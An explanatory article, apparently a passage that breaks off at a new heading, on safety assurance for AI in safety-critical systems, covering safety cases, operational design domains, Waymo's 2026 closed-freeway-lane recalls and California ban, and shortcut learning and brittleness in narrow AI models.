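# Assurance and human oversight of AI in safety-critical systems

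## What safety engineers mean by assurance

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure or kill people, or do comparable damage. Examples include flight controls, railway signals, nuclear shutdown systems, insulin pumps and the emergency braking in modern cars. The people who build such a system have to make it safe and also show, before anyone depends on it, that it is safe enough. Safety engineers call this second task assurance. They developed its methods for machines, and later computer programs, whose workings an engineer could inspect and explain. Systems that contain artificial intelligence (AI) now do some of the same work, and it is unclear how far those methods apply to them, or how much a human supervisor can compensate where the methods fall short.

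### Faults, errors and failures

Safety engineers distinguish between these words, which are interchangeable in everyday speech. Their distinctions mostly follow those in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004).

Suppose a car uses a camera and a computer to estimate how far away a pedestrian is, and the computer applies the brakes if the distance is too short. A programmer made a mistake in the formula that turns the camera's picture into a distance, but it matters only on steep hills. The mistake is a fault, meaning the known or presumed cause of a later problem. On flat roads the fault is dormant, and the car may run for years without a sign of it. On a steep hill it becomes active, and the computer stores a distance of 40 metres for a pedestrian who is 25 metres away. That wrong value is an error, a part of the system's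 state that may lead to a failure. A radar reading may still correct the distance before any harm happens. If nothing corrects it, the car brakes late. This is a failure, an event in which the system stops doing what it should.

A system's written specification can differ from what the system should do. Avižienis and colleagues also say a system has failed if it follows a specification that described the job badly. If a car's specification covers only people on marked crossings, and the car hits someone crossing elsewhere, the car has failed, even though every part worked as specified.

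*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) defines a hazard as a circumstance with an unacceptable risk of leading to harm. For the car, one hazard is moving towards a person without slowing down. Risk is usually the severity of a harm multiplied by its frequency. A car at speed may well kill a pedestrian it hits, so engineers treat the severity as fixed and try to reduce the frequency.

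Engineers look for hazards by asking what would happen if each of a system's outputs were late, wrong or absent. Automatic brakes, for example, can endanger a pedestrian by acting late or not at all, or the people in the car behind by reacting to a shadow. Fitting the brakes to remove one hazard introduces another, so engineers repeat the analysis after every change to the design. They also have to look for hazards that arise when no part has failed. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that many of the worst recent failures came wholly or partly from unforeseen interactions among components that each worked to specification, citing the crash of Air France flight 447.

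### A justified bound on failure

Bloomfield and Rushby describe assurance as the process of justifying a claim that a system will not do certain harmful things, or will do them only at a very low, stated rate. The rate might be once in a million demands, where a demand is an occasion on which the system has to act, such as a person stepping into a car's path. A carmaker that halves its collisions with pedestrians has built a better car but has not yet assured it, because nobody can tell from the improvement how many collisions to expect next year on different roads. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly welcome recent work on AI reliability but do not count it as assurance.

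Engineers have three classic strategies for reaching such a bound:

- **Fault avoidance** keeps mistakes out of the system, or removes them before use. A colleague reviews the distance formula and finds the slip before the car goes on sale.
- **Fault tolerance** accepts that some faults remain and stops the resulting errors from becoming failures. The radar overrules the camera.
- **Failure management and resilience** limit the damage once the system has failed. A failed train comes to a halt and the operator takes it out of service. After a crash, the railway revises its signalling.

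Established industries rely mainly on fault avoidance for the computers that control physical machinery. They use fault tolerance second, generally to handle hardware failures, and resilience as a last resort. This approach depends heavily on engineers understanding the design, because no feasible amount of testing is enough on its own to support claims about the rarest failures.

### How rare is rare enough

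The best-known target comes from civil aviation. Regulators require that a catastrophic failure, one that would prevent continued safe flight and landing, should not be expected to occur in the whole working life of all aircraft of a given type. Bloomfield and Rushby show how to convert this requirement into a failure rate. All the aircraft of a modern type together make between 100 million and a billion flights, averaging about 90 minutes each, for a total of up to about 1.5 billion flight hours. For no catastrophic failure to be likely in that time, the rate has to be around one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour.

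Milder failures are allowed to happen more often. The International Federation of Airworthiness describes this as an inverse relationship between an event's probability and the severity of its effect. European rules for one category of vertical take-off aircraft allow catastrophic failures once in a billion flight hours and minor ones once in a thousand.

Cars have no equally settled target, but Bloomfield and Rushby estimate what one might be. The United States has a little over 10 fatal accidents per billion miles driven, so a tenfold improvement would mean about one death per billion miles. At an average of 30 miles an hour, a car takes some 33 million hours to cover that distance, which gives a target of roughly 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. They round this to 10⁻⁷ and doubt that the public would accept it. Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, observed that Germany has about 3,200 traffic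 deaths a year and that even 320 deaths from driverless cars would be a disaster. If people want driverless cars to be 100 or 1,000 times safer than human drivers, the target becomes as strict as the one for airliners, or stricter.

Bloomfield and Rushby also offer rough labels for the whole range:

| Level of assurance | Order of the failure rate | Where it might apply |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptional | 10⁻¹² | Risks to humanity's survival |
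| Strong | 10⁻⁹ | Fatal accidents in airliners and cars |
| Modest | 10⁻⁶ | Lower levels of existing standards for aircraft software and industrial electronics |
| Weak | 10⁻³ | The lowest levels of the same standards |

They call these allocations speculative, since the right value depends on how many systems are in use, how people use them and what harm they can do. Some regulation sets no numerical target. British safety law requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable", and engineers there often aim to make each risk as low as reasonably practicable, or ALARP. Under that rule a developer has to show that further reductions would not be reasonable, which is a matter of judgement and harder to check than a rate.

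### The safety case

Once there is a target, someone has to explain why the system meets it. In Britain and in many industries elsewhere, this explanation is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The argument connects claims, which are statements about the system, to evidence, which can be observations, measurements or experiments. It usually does this by breaking one large claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each of them directly.

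*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) works through a simplified example of a pump that gives patients controlled doses of insulin. The top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. Before arguing for this claim, the developer has to specify which pump it covers, what counts as routine use, and what "adequately safe" means. In this example, it means that the risk from every hazard is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The developer then divides the claim into one claim for each known hazard, which are low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection, and keeps dividing these until test results or analyses can support each one directly. Such an argument makes its conclusion probable but not certain, so a good safety case also addresses the reasons it might be wrong.

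Safety cases began in the British nuclear industry. In 1957 a plutonium-producing reactor at Windscale caught fire, which led to the country's first Nuclear Installations Act and a nuclear inspectorate (Nuclear Engineering International, *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*). *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) dates the first adoption of safety cases to 1965, when the *Nuclear Installations Act 1965* consolidated the earlier law. Other industries adopted them after their own disasters, including offshore oil after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988 and, most recently, high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017.

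The change reflected a move from prescriptive to goal-based regulation. Prescriptive rules list what a company must do, and the company shows that it has done it. Under goal-based rules, the regulator sets the aim and the company argues that its own design achieves it, which suits technology that changes faster than regulators can rewrite the rules. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) reviewed the use of safety cases in six British industries and found that both companies and regulators needed training. Where they lacked experience, safety cases could become over-complex documents that existed mainly to satisfy the regulator.

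### Do safety cases work?

On 2 September 2006, fuel leaked onto a hot pipe in a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft flying over Afghanistan. The aircraft caught fire and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) describes how the aircraft's safety case was produced. The Ministry of Defence had outsourced the work to the aircraft's manufacturers. The crews and engineers who operated the Nimrod had no part in it, and very few knew the safety case existed. About 40% of the risks were not properly closed off, including the fatal one. The bay where fuel could meet pipes at 400 degrees had no fire suppression system.

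Haddon-Cave, the judge who led the official review of the loss, called the result "a lamentable job from start to finish". The review also concluded that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have saved the aircraft. Haddon-Cave therefore wanted to keep safety cases, but to make them shorter, have them written in-house with the people who fly and maintain the equipment, and rename them "risk cases" so that nobody starts by assuming the equipment is safe.

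Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, doubts the safety case method. Hawkins sums up the objections. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, they often start when the design is finished and too expensive to change, and the work easily turns into producing a document. Leveson (2011) added in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates.

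Wilkinson, in *"The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation": A review*, replied that Leveson gave no source for the accident rates and that published North Sea data did not support them. Wilkinson had helped to develop the British offshore regime he was defending, and the data series he cites starts in the late 1990s, several years after the regime did, so it cannot show what effect the change had. His answer on confirmation bias is more persuasive. British and Australian regulators are supposed to challenge the safety case, and the method depends on their doing this well. He also cites a 2003 study by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that safety cases improve the identification and control of hazards. The study reviewed literature on perceived benefits, so it is better evidence of what practitioners believe than of how many accidents they avoided.

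Researchers who work on safety cases concede most of this. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call the evidence base poor, but they reply that hardly any safety activity has been shown to be worth its cost, because major accidents are rare and their absence is hard to attribute to anything. They argue that it is more useful to ask whether safety cases do better than alternatives such as detailed prescriptive standards. This seems fair, but it gives no reason to prefer safety cases to those alternatives.

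The value of a safety case depends largely on how hard people have tried to find faults in it. Hawkins proposes that developers stop after each layer of the argument and look for challenges to it. Some challenges contradict a claim directly. For example, a car's makers claim that it always brakes for adults in daylight, and someone finds a recording in which it did not. Other challenges weaken the support for a claim without showing that it is false, as when a reviewer notices that all the tests took place on one dry track.

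### Narrow AI and general-purpose models

"AI" covers two kinds of component that enter a safety argument in different ways. The first, narrow AI, is trained and tested for one defined task. Habli and colleagues give the examples of a neural network that identifies pedestrians and a system that recommends treatments to doctors. Engineers can say, at least roughly, what a wrong answer is and trace its consequences, such as a vehicle not braking because the network missed a pedestrian.

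A general-purpose model is one whose makers had no particular final use in mind. Large language models, which generate text in response to a user's request, are the familiar example. Since hazards depend on use, nobody can list them all for such a model until someone builds it into a particular system. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the consultancy Adelard wrote for the British nuclear regulator, mentions models that summarise plant data for operators and models that draft safety documents. Adelard also expects off-the-shelf products to contain more and more code written by language models, so a plant may come to depend on a model that its operator never chose. Habli and colleagues report that work is well under way to incorporate models that handle both images and language into road vehicles. Several leading AI developers refer to safety cases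 in their own risk frameworks, although the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* describes the method's suitability for general-purpose AI as contested.

### Why learned components trouble the classic method

The conventional way of gaining confidence in an engineered system is hard to apply to both kinds of AI. It relies on tracing the designers' intention through to the finished product. Bloomfield and Rushby divide this work into three checks: that the specification meets the safety requirements, that the program meets the specification, and that anything extra in the program is harmless. In conventional software, an engineer who doubts the car's distance formula can find the line of code, read it and work out what it does on a hill.

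A learned pedestrian detector has no such line. Its developers collect pictures, most of them labelled with the right answer, and a training procedure adjusts a very large set of internal numbers until the program's answers mostly match the labels. The engineers can read all of these numbers and still not know why the detector works or which pictures it will get wrong.

Adelard notes that nobody can write a complete specification of what a person looks like in an image, and that if anyone could, the job would probably not need AI. The training data serve as the specification instead, so any gaps in the data become gaps in the specification. The terms "error" and "fault" also become harder to apply. If a detector misses people in dark coats, there is an error in Adelard's sense, because the behaviour departs from what the designers intended. But the fault is hard to locate, because it may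 lie in the choice of pictures, in the training procedure or in no single place. Adelard calls the notion of a fault inside an AI component contestable.

Repair is difficult for the same reason. Retraining the detector on more pictures of dark coats changes its behaviour on every input and may introduce new errors elsewhere, so the developer has to repeat all the testing. By contrast, a programmer who corrects the distance formula can usually predict what else the change will affect. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that fault avoidance, the strategy that established industries rely on most, cannot be the main strategy for AI.

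## The conditions a system is designed for

Engineers who cannot rule out mistakes inside a learned component can still limit where it operates. They choose a set of conditions, gather evidence that the system is safe in them, and try to keep it out of all others. Conventional machines have such limits too. A crane has a rated load, and an aircraft has a flight envelope, the range of speeds, altitudes and loads in which it can fly safely. A failure rate means little without such limits, since a driverless car that rarely fails in sunny weather in Phoenix may fail often in a Boston snowstorm.

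A system's design envelope is the set of conditions that engineers designed it for and have shown it works in. The operational design domain (ODD) is the part of this set that they write down. California's regulations for driverless cars mention area, road type, speed, weather and time of day, and allow for other constraints. An ODD might specify the age of the patients for a medical device, or the range of temperatures and pressures for a controller in a chemical plant.

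Alphabet's robotaxi company, Waymo, describes its operational design domain (ODD) in *Advice Letter 0004 (Tier 2)* (2026), a filing to California's public utilities regulator. The domain covers freeways, city streets, rural roads and car parks within a mapped area, at every speed limit and hour of the day, and in all weather except widespread snow or ice on the road. The description does not mention closed lanes, roadworks or police officers directing traffic. ODD descriptions often omit conditions that seem too obvious to state, and "freeways" here presumably means open ones.

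### Written, trained and tested conditions

A learned system has three boundaries, set by the conditions its makers wrote down, the conditions represented in its training data, and the conditions in which its makers tested it. People tend to speak of these as a single domain.

Suppose a hospital buys a program that looks for pneumonia on chest X-rays. The manufacturer sells it for use on all adults. Most of the training images show patients who were well enough to stand, and the tests took place at two hospitals with new scanners. A bedridden adult X-rayed with an old portable machine falls within the stated conditions of use, but the training data contains few similar cases and the tests included none. The hospital can use the program on this patient without breaking a rule, even though nobody has evidence that it works for them.

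The boundaries rarely coincide because they have different origins. An ODD is a short text in broad categories, written partly for a regulator. Training data come from wherever the developer could collect them, so they contain mostly common events. Tests can cover only what the people planning them have thought of. These mismatches cause problems, especially when the ODD includes conditions that the data and tests don't adequately cover. Habli and colleagues draw on a method called AMLAS for the part of a safety case where developers have to justify their choice of training and test data.

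Regulators try to close the gap by requiring tests across the whole domain. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company applying for its first permit to have driven at least 50,000 autonomous miles on public roads "throughout the intended operational design domain". But those miles may include few or no encounters with rare conditions. If a car met a closed freeway lane once in every 10,000 miles, it would meet about five in 50,000 miles, too few to show that it handles them reliably.

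Supervised driving also provides the least direct evidence about the AI in atypical traffic, where evidence is scarcest, unless the company later reconstructs what the car would have done. Waymo notes that the trained drivers who sit behind the wheel in some of its operations are more likely to take over in such traffic.

### Inside or outside, noticed or unnoticed

Once a system is in use, it can be in one of four situations, each of which calls for a different response.

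| Situation | Example | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the domain and handled | A pedestrian steps out on a dry street and the car brakes in time | The system carries on, and the developer keeps the record as evidence |
| Inside the domain, but rare and mishandled | The car drives past a stopped school bus with flashing red lights | A separate safeguard limits the harm, and the developer repairs the system or narrows the domain |
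| Outside the domain and noticed | Snow begins to settle and the car registers it | The system moves to a simpler, safer behaviour, or hands over to a person in good time |
| Outside the domain and unnoticed | Cones have fallen over, and the car enters a work zone as if the lane were open | Limits that do not depend on the AI recognising the problem keep the car out, or slow it down |

School buses are common on city streets, so they are clearly within the domain. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, is examining numerous incidents in which Waymo cars passed stopped school buses. Most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed a software remedy. A developer can therefore know that its system mishandles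 a situation, believe it has fixed the problem, and be wrong.

A system may also detect a condition and still not respond safely. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo recalled cars in May 2026 because, on faster roads, they could slow down without stopping after detecting a lane that might be too flooded to cross. NHTSA records that Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent remedy, which narrowed the conditions in which it let the cars run.

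The case in the last row of the table is the most dangerous, because nothing triggers the system to slow down, warn anyone or ask for help, and a person supervising it may have no reason to step in. Learned components are particularly prone to such silent failures, since they usually produce an answer even for inputs unlike anything in their training data.

### Safety outside the domain

California DMV rules require a manufacturer to identify the operational design domain and certify that its cars are designed to be incapable of driving themselves outside it. Geographic limits are fairly easy to enforce, because the software can refuse any trip that crosses them. Limits on conditions that can change during a trip are much harder to enforce, because the car has to detect the change and even then cannot simply switch itself off at 60 miles an hour. Waymo states that a car meeting conditions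 outside its operating limits can achieve a "minimal risk condition", typically by pulling over and stopping somewhere safe.

Researchers at the University of York address this problem in a method called SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments), on which Habli and colleagues base the system-level part of their safety case. A developer who follows SACE defines the operating context and argues that the system is safe within it, and also that it stays acceptably safe if it leaves that context. The second argument requires evidence that the system can detect the departure and that its response is safe where it happens, since pulling over may be safe on a wide shoulder but dangerous in a tunnel. This argument matters because a system can leave its operating context without moving, such as when the weather changes or a road crew puts out cones.

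Carmakers have a standard for a closely related problem. ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise even when everything works as designed, because the design is not good enough for the situation or because people misuse it in foreseeable ways. For example, a working camera may miss a pedestrian against a low sun. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers hazards from malfunctions, such as a sensor that stops working.

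The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they are hazardous. Developers reduce the known hazardous scenarios by improving the design or restricting the system's use. They look for unknown ones through varied testing and by monitoring cars on the road. Even when the developer knows about a hazard, such as black ice, the car may be unable to detect it. California now expects the safety case in a permit application to cover the safety of the intended function.

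### Micro-ODDs

An ODD as broad as "freeways in all weather except snow" contains very different conditions, and evidence from the easy ones can hide a lack of evidence from the hard ones. Philip Koopman and colleagues proposed in 2019 that engineers divide a domain into micro-ODDs, small sub-domains each with its own rules and evidence.

Their original concern was the distance a car should keep from the vehicle in front. Ignoring reaction time, a car travelling at speed *v* needs a distance of about *v*²/(2*μg*) to stop, where *μ* is the friction between tyre and road and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At 20 metres per second, or about 45 miles an hour, that is roughly 25 metres on a dry road (*μ* = 0.8), 50 metres on a wet one (*μ* = 0.4) and 200 metres on ice (*μ* = 0.1). A car with one rule for its whole domain would always have to keep the distance needed on ice, which would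 make it almost useless in traffic. With a micro-ODD for each surface, it can keep a short distance on dry roads and a long one on ice.

This gain depends on the car correctly identifying which micro-ODD it is in. If it classifies an icy road as dry, a proof that its dry-road rule is safe does not apply. The approach therefore concentrates much of the uncertainty in the moments when the car passes from one micro-ODD to another.

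The number of sub-domains also grows quickly. Five types of road, four kinds of weather, day or night, and three kinds of traffic control make 120 combinations. If a company spread California's 50,000 test miles evenly across them, each would get a little over 400 miles. The calculation is still useful because it shows developers and regulators where the evidence is thin. For a robotaxi, "freeway with one lane closed by cones, at night" would be a separate sub-domain, and miles driven on open freeways would not count toward it.

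### Waymo's freeway record in 2026

Waymo had driven on California freeways for years before it began offering public rides on them in November 2025, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs for a closed ramp and into a planned construction zone. Five more such events followed on 19 April. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures.

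On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributed the problem to software that wrongly gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The first is an error in weighing hazards the car has detected, and the second is an error in detection.

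Waymo restricted freeway driving again and decided on 8 June to issue a recall, which in this case meant a software update. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them higher priority, and reduced speed when the car detected that it might already be in one. Waymo also took steps to keep its cars away from planned closures and used more remote assistance, in which staff help a car from a distance. It began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, and by 29 June every car capable of driverless operation had the update.

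Waymo's cars began entering closed lanes again in the autumn. The company's next recall filing, as reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), lists eight such incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo had updated its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed freeway lanes, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) dates the last three incidents to 5 November, which would be before the update. The account drawn from the filing is the better evidence, and it implies that the update was not enough.

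At about the same time, California Highway Patrol officers were running a traffic break on Interstate 280, in which police vehicles slow the traffic behind them. A Waymo car tried to pass them and, according to Rivers, drove briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked its way.

The California DMV restricted Waymo's freeway driving from 11 November. The order applies to both the company's deployment and driverless testing permits, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Although the order applies only in California, Waymo also suspended freeway rides in its other markets, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It continues to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

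On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls. One concerned closed freeway lanes and had no permanent remedy yet. The other concerned intersections where police or other emergency personnel direct traffic by hand. Waymo filed this second recall after a collision in which, Claims Journal reports, one of its cars had followed an officer's directions but something then temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo had completed an update for this problem on 6 November.

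Reports differ on how many cars these recalls cover. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report that gives 3,871 for the November recalls. The June filing gives the same number, but it covered only cars with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system. NHTSA repeated the number in its letter acknowledging the June recall. For November, Rivers gives 4,488 cars for each recall, including both fifth- and sixth-generation systems, and Wilkins gives "over 4,400". The lower figure most likely comes from the June recall. The two November recalls appear to cover the same fleet, so adding them would count every car twice.

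### Does a closed lane lie inside the domain?

Driving in a closed lane is arguably not one of the conditions a self-driving car is designed for. Nobody is supposed to drive there, and a developer has little reason to design a car to travel at speed among road workers. Closures are also temporary, so a map of the approved area may not show them.

One argument that closed freeway lanes fall within Waymo's operational design domain (ODD) is that the written ODD includes freeways at all hours and makes no exception for roadworks. Anyone who drives on freeways regularly will encounter a closed lane. Waymo also treated its vehicles' entries into closed lanes as a defect in its driving system, and promised to improve how the system "navigates closed freeway lanes".

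Separating the approach to a closure from the closed lane itself resolves much of the disagreement. Approaching a row of cones is part of ordinary freeway driving, so it lies inside the domain, and the car should recognise the closure and stay out. A car that has already passed the cones is outside the domain and should slow down, avoid the workers and either leave the lane or stop safely. Waymo's June remedy was meant to improve recognition before entry and reduce speed afterwards. The distinction does not excuse the incidents, because a car that drives into a closure has either mishandled a condition inside its domain or left the domain without responding properly. A safety case has to deal with both failures.

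An officer's hand signal is easier to classify as within the design conditions. The intersection is on an approved street, and Waymo says that it designs its cars to be capable of complying with traffic laws wherever they operate, which includes obeying an officer. The collision behind the recall shows how narrow the mishandled condition can be. The car had read the signal correctly at first, and Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped, which suggests that the car moved off once it lost sight of the officer. A human driver would normally assume that the order still applied. A test in which the officer stays in plain view would not reveal this defect, but it would still add "police directing traffic" to the list of tested conditions.

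A traffic break is similar, except that the police signal by how they move their vehicles. A car that classifies those vehicles only as slow traffic may try to overtake. In each of these cases, the right response depends on the meaning of something the sensors can plainly detect, and that meaning is hard to capture in a domain defined by roads, speeds and weather.

### Who decides?

The company writes the first version of the ODD, and in California the DMV has to approve it. The company can then set stricter limits than its permit requires. Waymo reserves the right to change its operating limits by time of day, road feature or weather, for some or all of its cars. It did so after the floods and after its cars entered construction zones in spring.

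Companies also do much of the classifying after an accident. Federal crash reports include an entry for whether the car was within its ODD. Waymo answered "Yes" for a freeway crash it reported in May 2026, according to the copy in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), which notes that the company submits these reports itself. An outside investigator should not treat such an answer as settled, particularly when the written domain is as broad as Waymo's.

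Public officials can further restrict where autonomous vehicles operate. California's new rules let emergency officials send a company an electronic boundary around an area, and California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reports that the company then has to direct its cars to leave or avoid it within two minutes. This helps at a fire or a flood because it does not depend on each car recognising the danger, but it is less useful when an officer at an intersection has just signalled a car to stop.

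In November the DMV itself imposed new limits on driverless freeway operations. Its spokesman, Jonathan Groveman, told KQED in *'Hazard to Public Safety'* that these operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering zones where people were working. He stressed that the latest incidents came after earlier restrictions and corrective action. The department wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards before it lifts the order.

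Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and the recalls standard steps in its approach to safety. It said the closed-lane events had caused no collisions or injuries and pointed to its record of fewer serious crashes than human drivers. In January, however, Waymo said the human benchmarks in that comparison were for surface streets, so the comparison could be accurate and still be of little use for judging the risk to a worker behind cones on a freeway.

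The description "isolated" is harder to accept. The recall filings describe 24 entries between April and November: six in Phoenix, seven in the Bay Area in May, and 11 in the autumn. Several came in single-day clusters, which is to be expected when every car runs similar software and can mishandle the same closure. Nobody has published how many closures the cars passed correctly, so a failure rate cannot be calculated. Even without one, the DMV concluded that two rounds of corrections had not solved the problem.

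The order bars Waymo's driverless cars from every California freeway, even though most stretches have no roadworks. A ban limited to closed lanes would be more precise, but it would rely on the cars to recognise closed lanes, which they had failed to do. Software can identify freeways from a map. Until Waymo can show that its cars detect closures reliably, it and the DMV can enforce only the wider ban.

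## Why narrow AI fails abruptly outside those conditions

A brittle failure is a sudden, large loss of performance after a small or unforeseen change in conditions, often without warning. A pedestrian detector is brittle if it works almost perfectly in clear weather but misses two out of five people in fog. Engineers would call it graceful degradation if the detector's errors rose slowly as the fog thickened, giving the car time to slow down. In a recent example of brittleness, Waymo cars that drove competently on open freeways steered between cones into closed lanes.

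Some errors are random. Even in clear weather, the detector will occasionally miss somebody, perhaps because of an odd posture or a glint on the lens. Engineers can estimate the rate of such errors by counting them. An attacker, however, chooses the input to make the system fail, for instance by putting a sticker on a road sign, so error rates from ordinary traffic reveal little about the danger. *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* (Carchidi, 2026) relays a comparison with an all-terrain car, which has to cope with bumpy roads (faulty data), bad weather (unfamiliar data) and GPS tampering (attacks). Brittleness is mostly a problem with unfamiliar data.

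### What an average error rate hides

Suppose a detector misses 0.1% of the pedestrians it meets in normal conditions and 40% of those it meets in fog. Its developer tests it in a dry city, where 0.2% of encounters happen in fog. A company then uses it on a coast where the share is 10%. In 10,000 encounters, the results would be roughly these:

| | Dry city | Foggy coast |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters in normal conditions | 9,980 | 9,000 |
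| Pedestrians missed in normal conditions | 10 | 9 |
| Encounters in fog | 20 | 1,000 |
| Pedestrians missed in fog | 8 | 400 |
| Average error rate | 0.18% | 4.1% |

The detector is the same in both places, but its average error rate is about 23 times as high on the coast.

The detector is 400 times as likely to miss a pedestrian in fog as in normal conditions, so its average miss rate of 0.18%, or about one in every 550 encounters, does not apply in all conditions. Even in the dry city, fog accounts for 8 of the 18 misses. Because misses cluster in fog, a car with a good record over the year could miss two in every five pedestrians on a single foggy morning.

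Developers who watch only the average may fix the wrong thing. If they halve the error rate in normal conditions, the average falls from 0.18% to 0.13% in the dry city, but only from 4.09% to 4.05% on the coast. A small test may also miss the problem. In 1,000 encounters in the dry city, only about two would be in fog, and the detector would have a 36% chance of getting both right (0.6 × 0.6).

A developer who suspects that a model performs worse in fog can measure its performance there separately. This is harder when nobody knows which condition matters, and that depends on what the model has learned.

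### Learning the wrong cue

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail in more demanding conditions. In one example, a small neural network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures arranged in the same way, but it did no better than guessing once the shapes could appear anywhere, because it had learned to classify them by position instead of shape.

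The training pictures could be classified equally well by shape or by position, though a person would assume the task was about shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked, because the moons were smaller. The standard test could not expose the problem. Developers usually split one collection of data at random into training and test sets, so a cue that accompanies the right answer in one also accompanies it in the other.

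Medical imaging models can also perform worse on X-rays from hospitals they were not trained on. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, trained networks to find pneumonia on chest X-rays. They measured performance by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A network trained on X-rays from two hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those systems, but 0.815 on X-rays from a third system, in Indiana.

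Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH ones. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at the lungs, would have achieved an AUC of 0.861. A network could easily do this, because Zech and colleagues trained one to recognise either hospital system from the image more than 99.9% of the time.

*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, stresses that a network's ability to recognise the hospital does not prove that it uses the hospital to diagnose pneumonia. A further experiment by Zech and colleagues comes close to proving that it does. They assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital system, and varied only how common pneumonia was at each. When it was equally common at both, the network did about as well in Indiana as at the two systems it was trained on. When it was roughly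 ten times as common at one of them, the network's score at those two systems rose, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana. The Indiana data contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

A shortcut can also make a medical model less useful in the cases where doctors most need it. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, which shows up on the X-ray. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier model that detected collapsed lungs with an AUC of 0.940 when a drain was visible and 0.770 when it was not. Patients without a drain are mostly those whose doctors have not yet acted on the diagnosis.

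### Models that score alike and behave differently

Two models trained in the same way often fail in different ways, so the data alone does not determine which shortcut a model learns. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do about equally well on the standard test. Arbitrary details determine which of these models the procedure produces.

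Researchers trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed, a number that sets the chance elements of training. On ordinary photographs, the models' accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A model's rank on the ordinary photographs barely predicted its rank on the pixelated ones. The result was similar for ten models that detect diabetic eye disease. Their performance varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. There were only 287 such images, but chance would not readily explain the difference.

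Models can disagree about individual patients even when conditions have not changed. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 1,500 models on five kinds of medical image, in batches of 50 whose models differed only in some of their starting values. Statistical tests could almost never distinguish the best model in a batch from the rest. Yet the 50 models failed to agree on 1.2% of images in the most consistent batch, which classified blood cells, and on 50% in the least consistent, which classified breast ultrasounds. Some models may have been better than others, since a small test set can hide real differences, but a hospital choosing between them would have had no good way to tell which.

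Test results for one trained model therefore do not automatically apply to another, even if only the random seed used in training differs.

### Moving to another hospital

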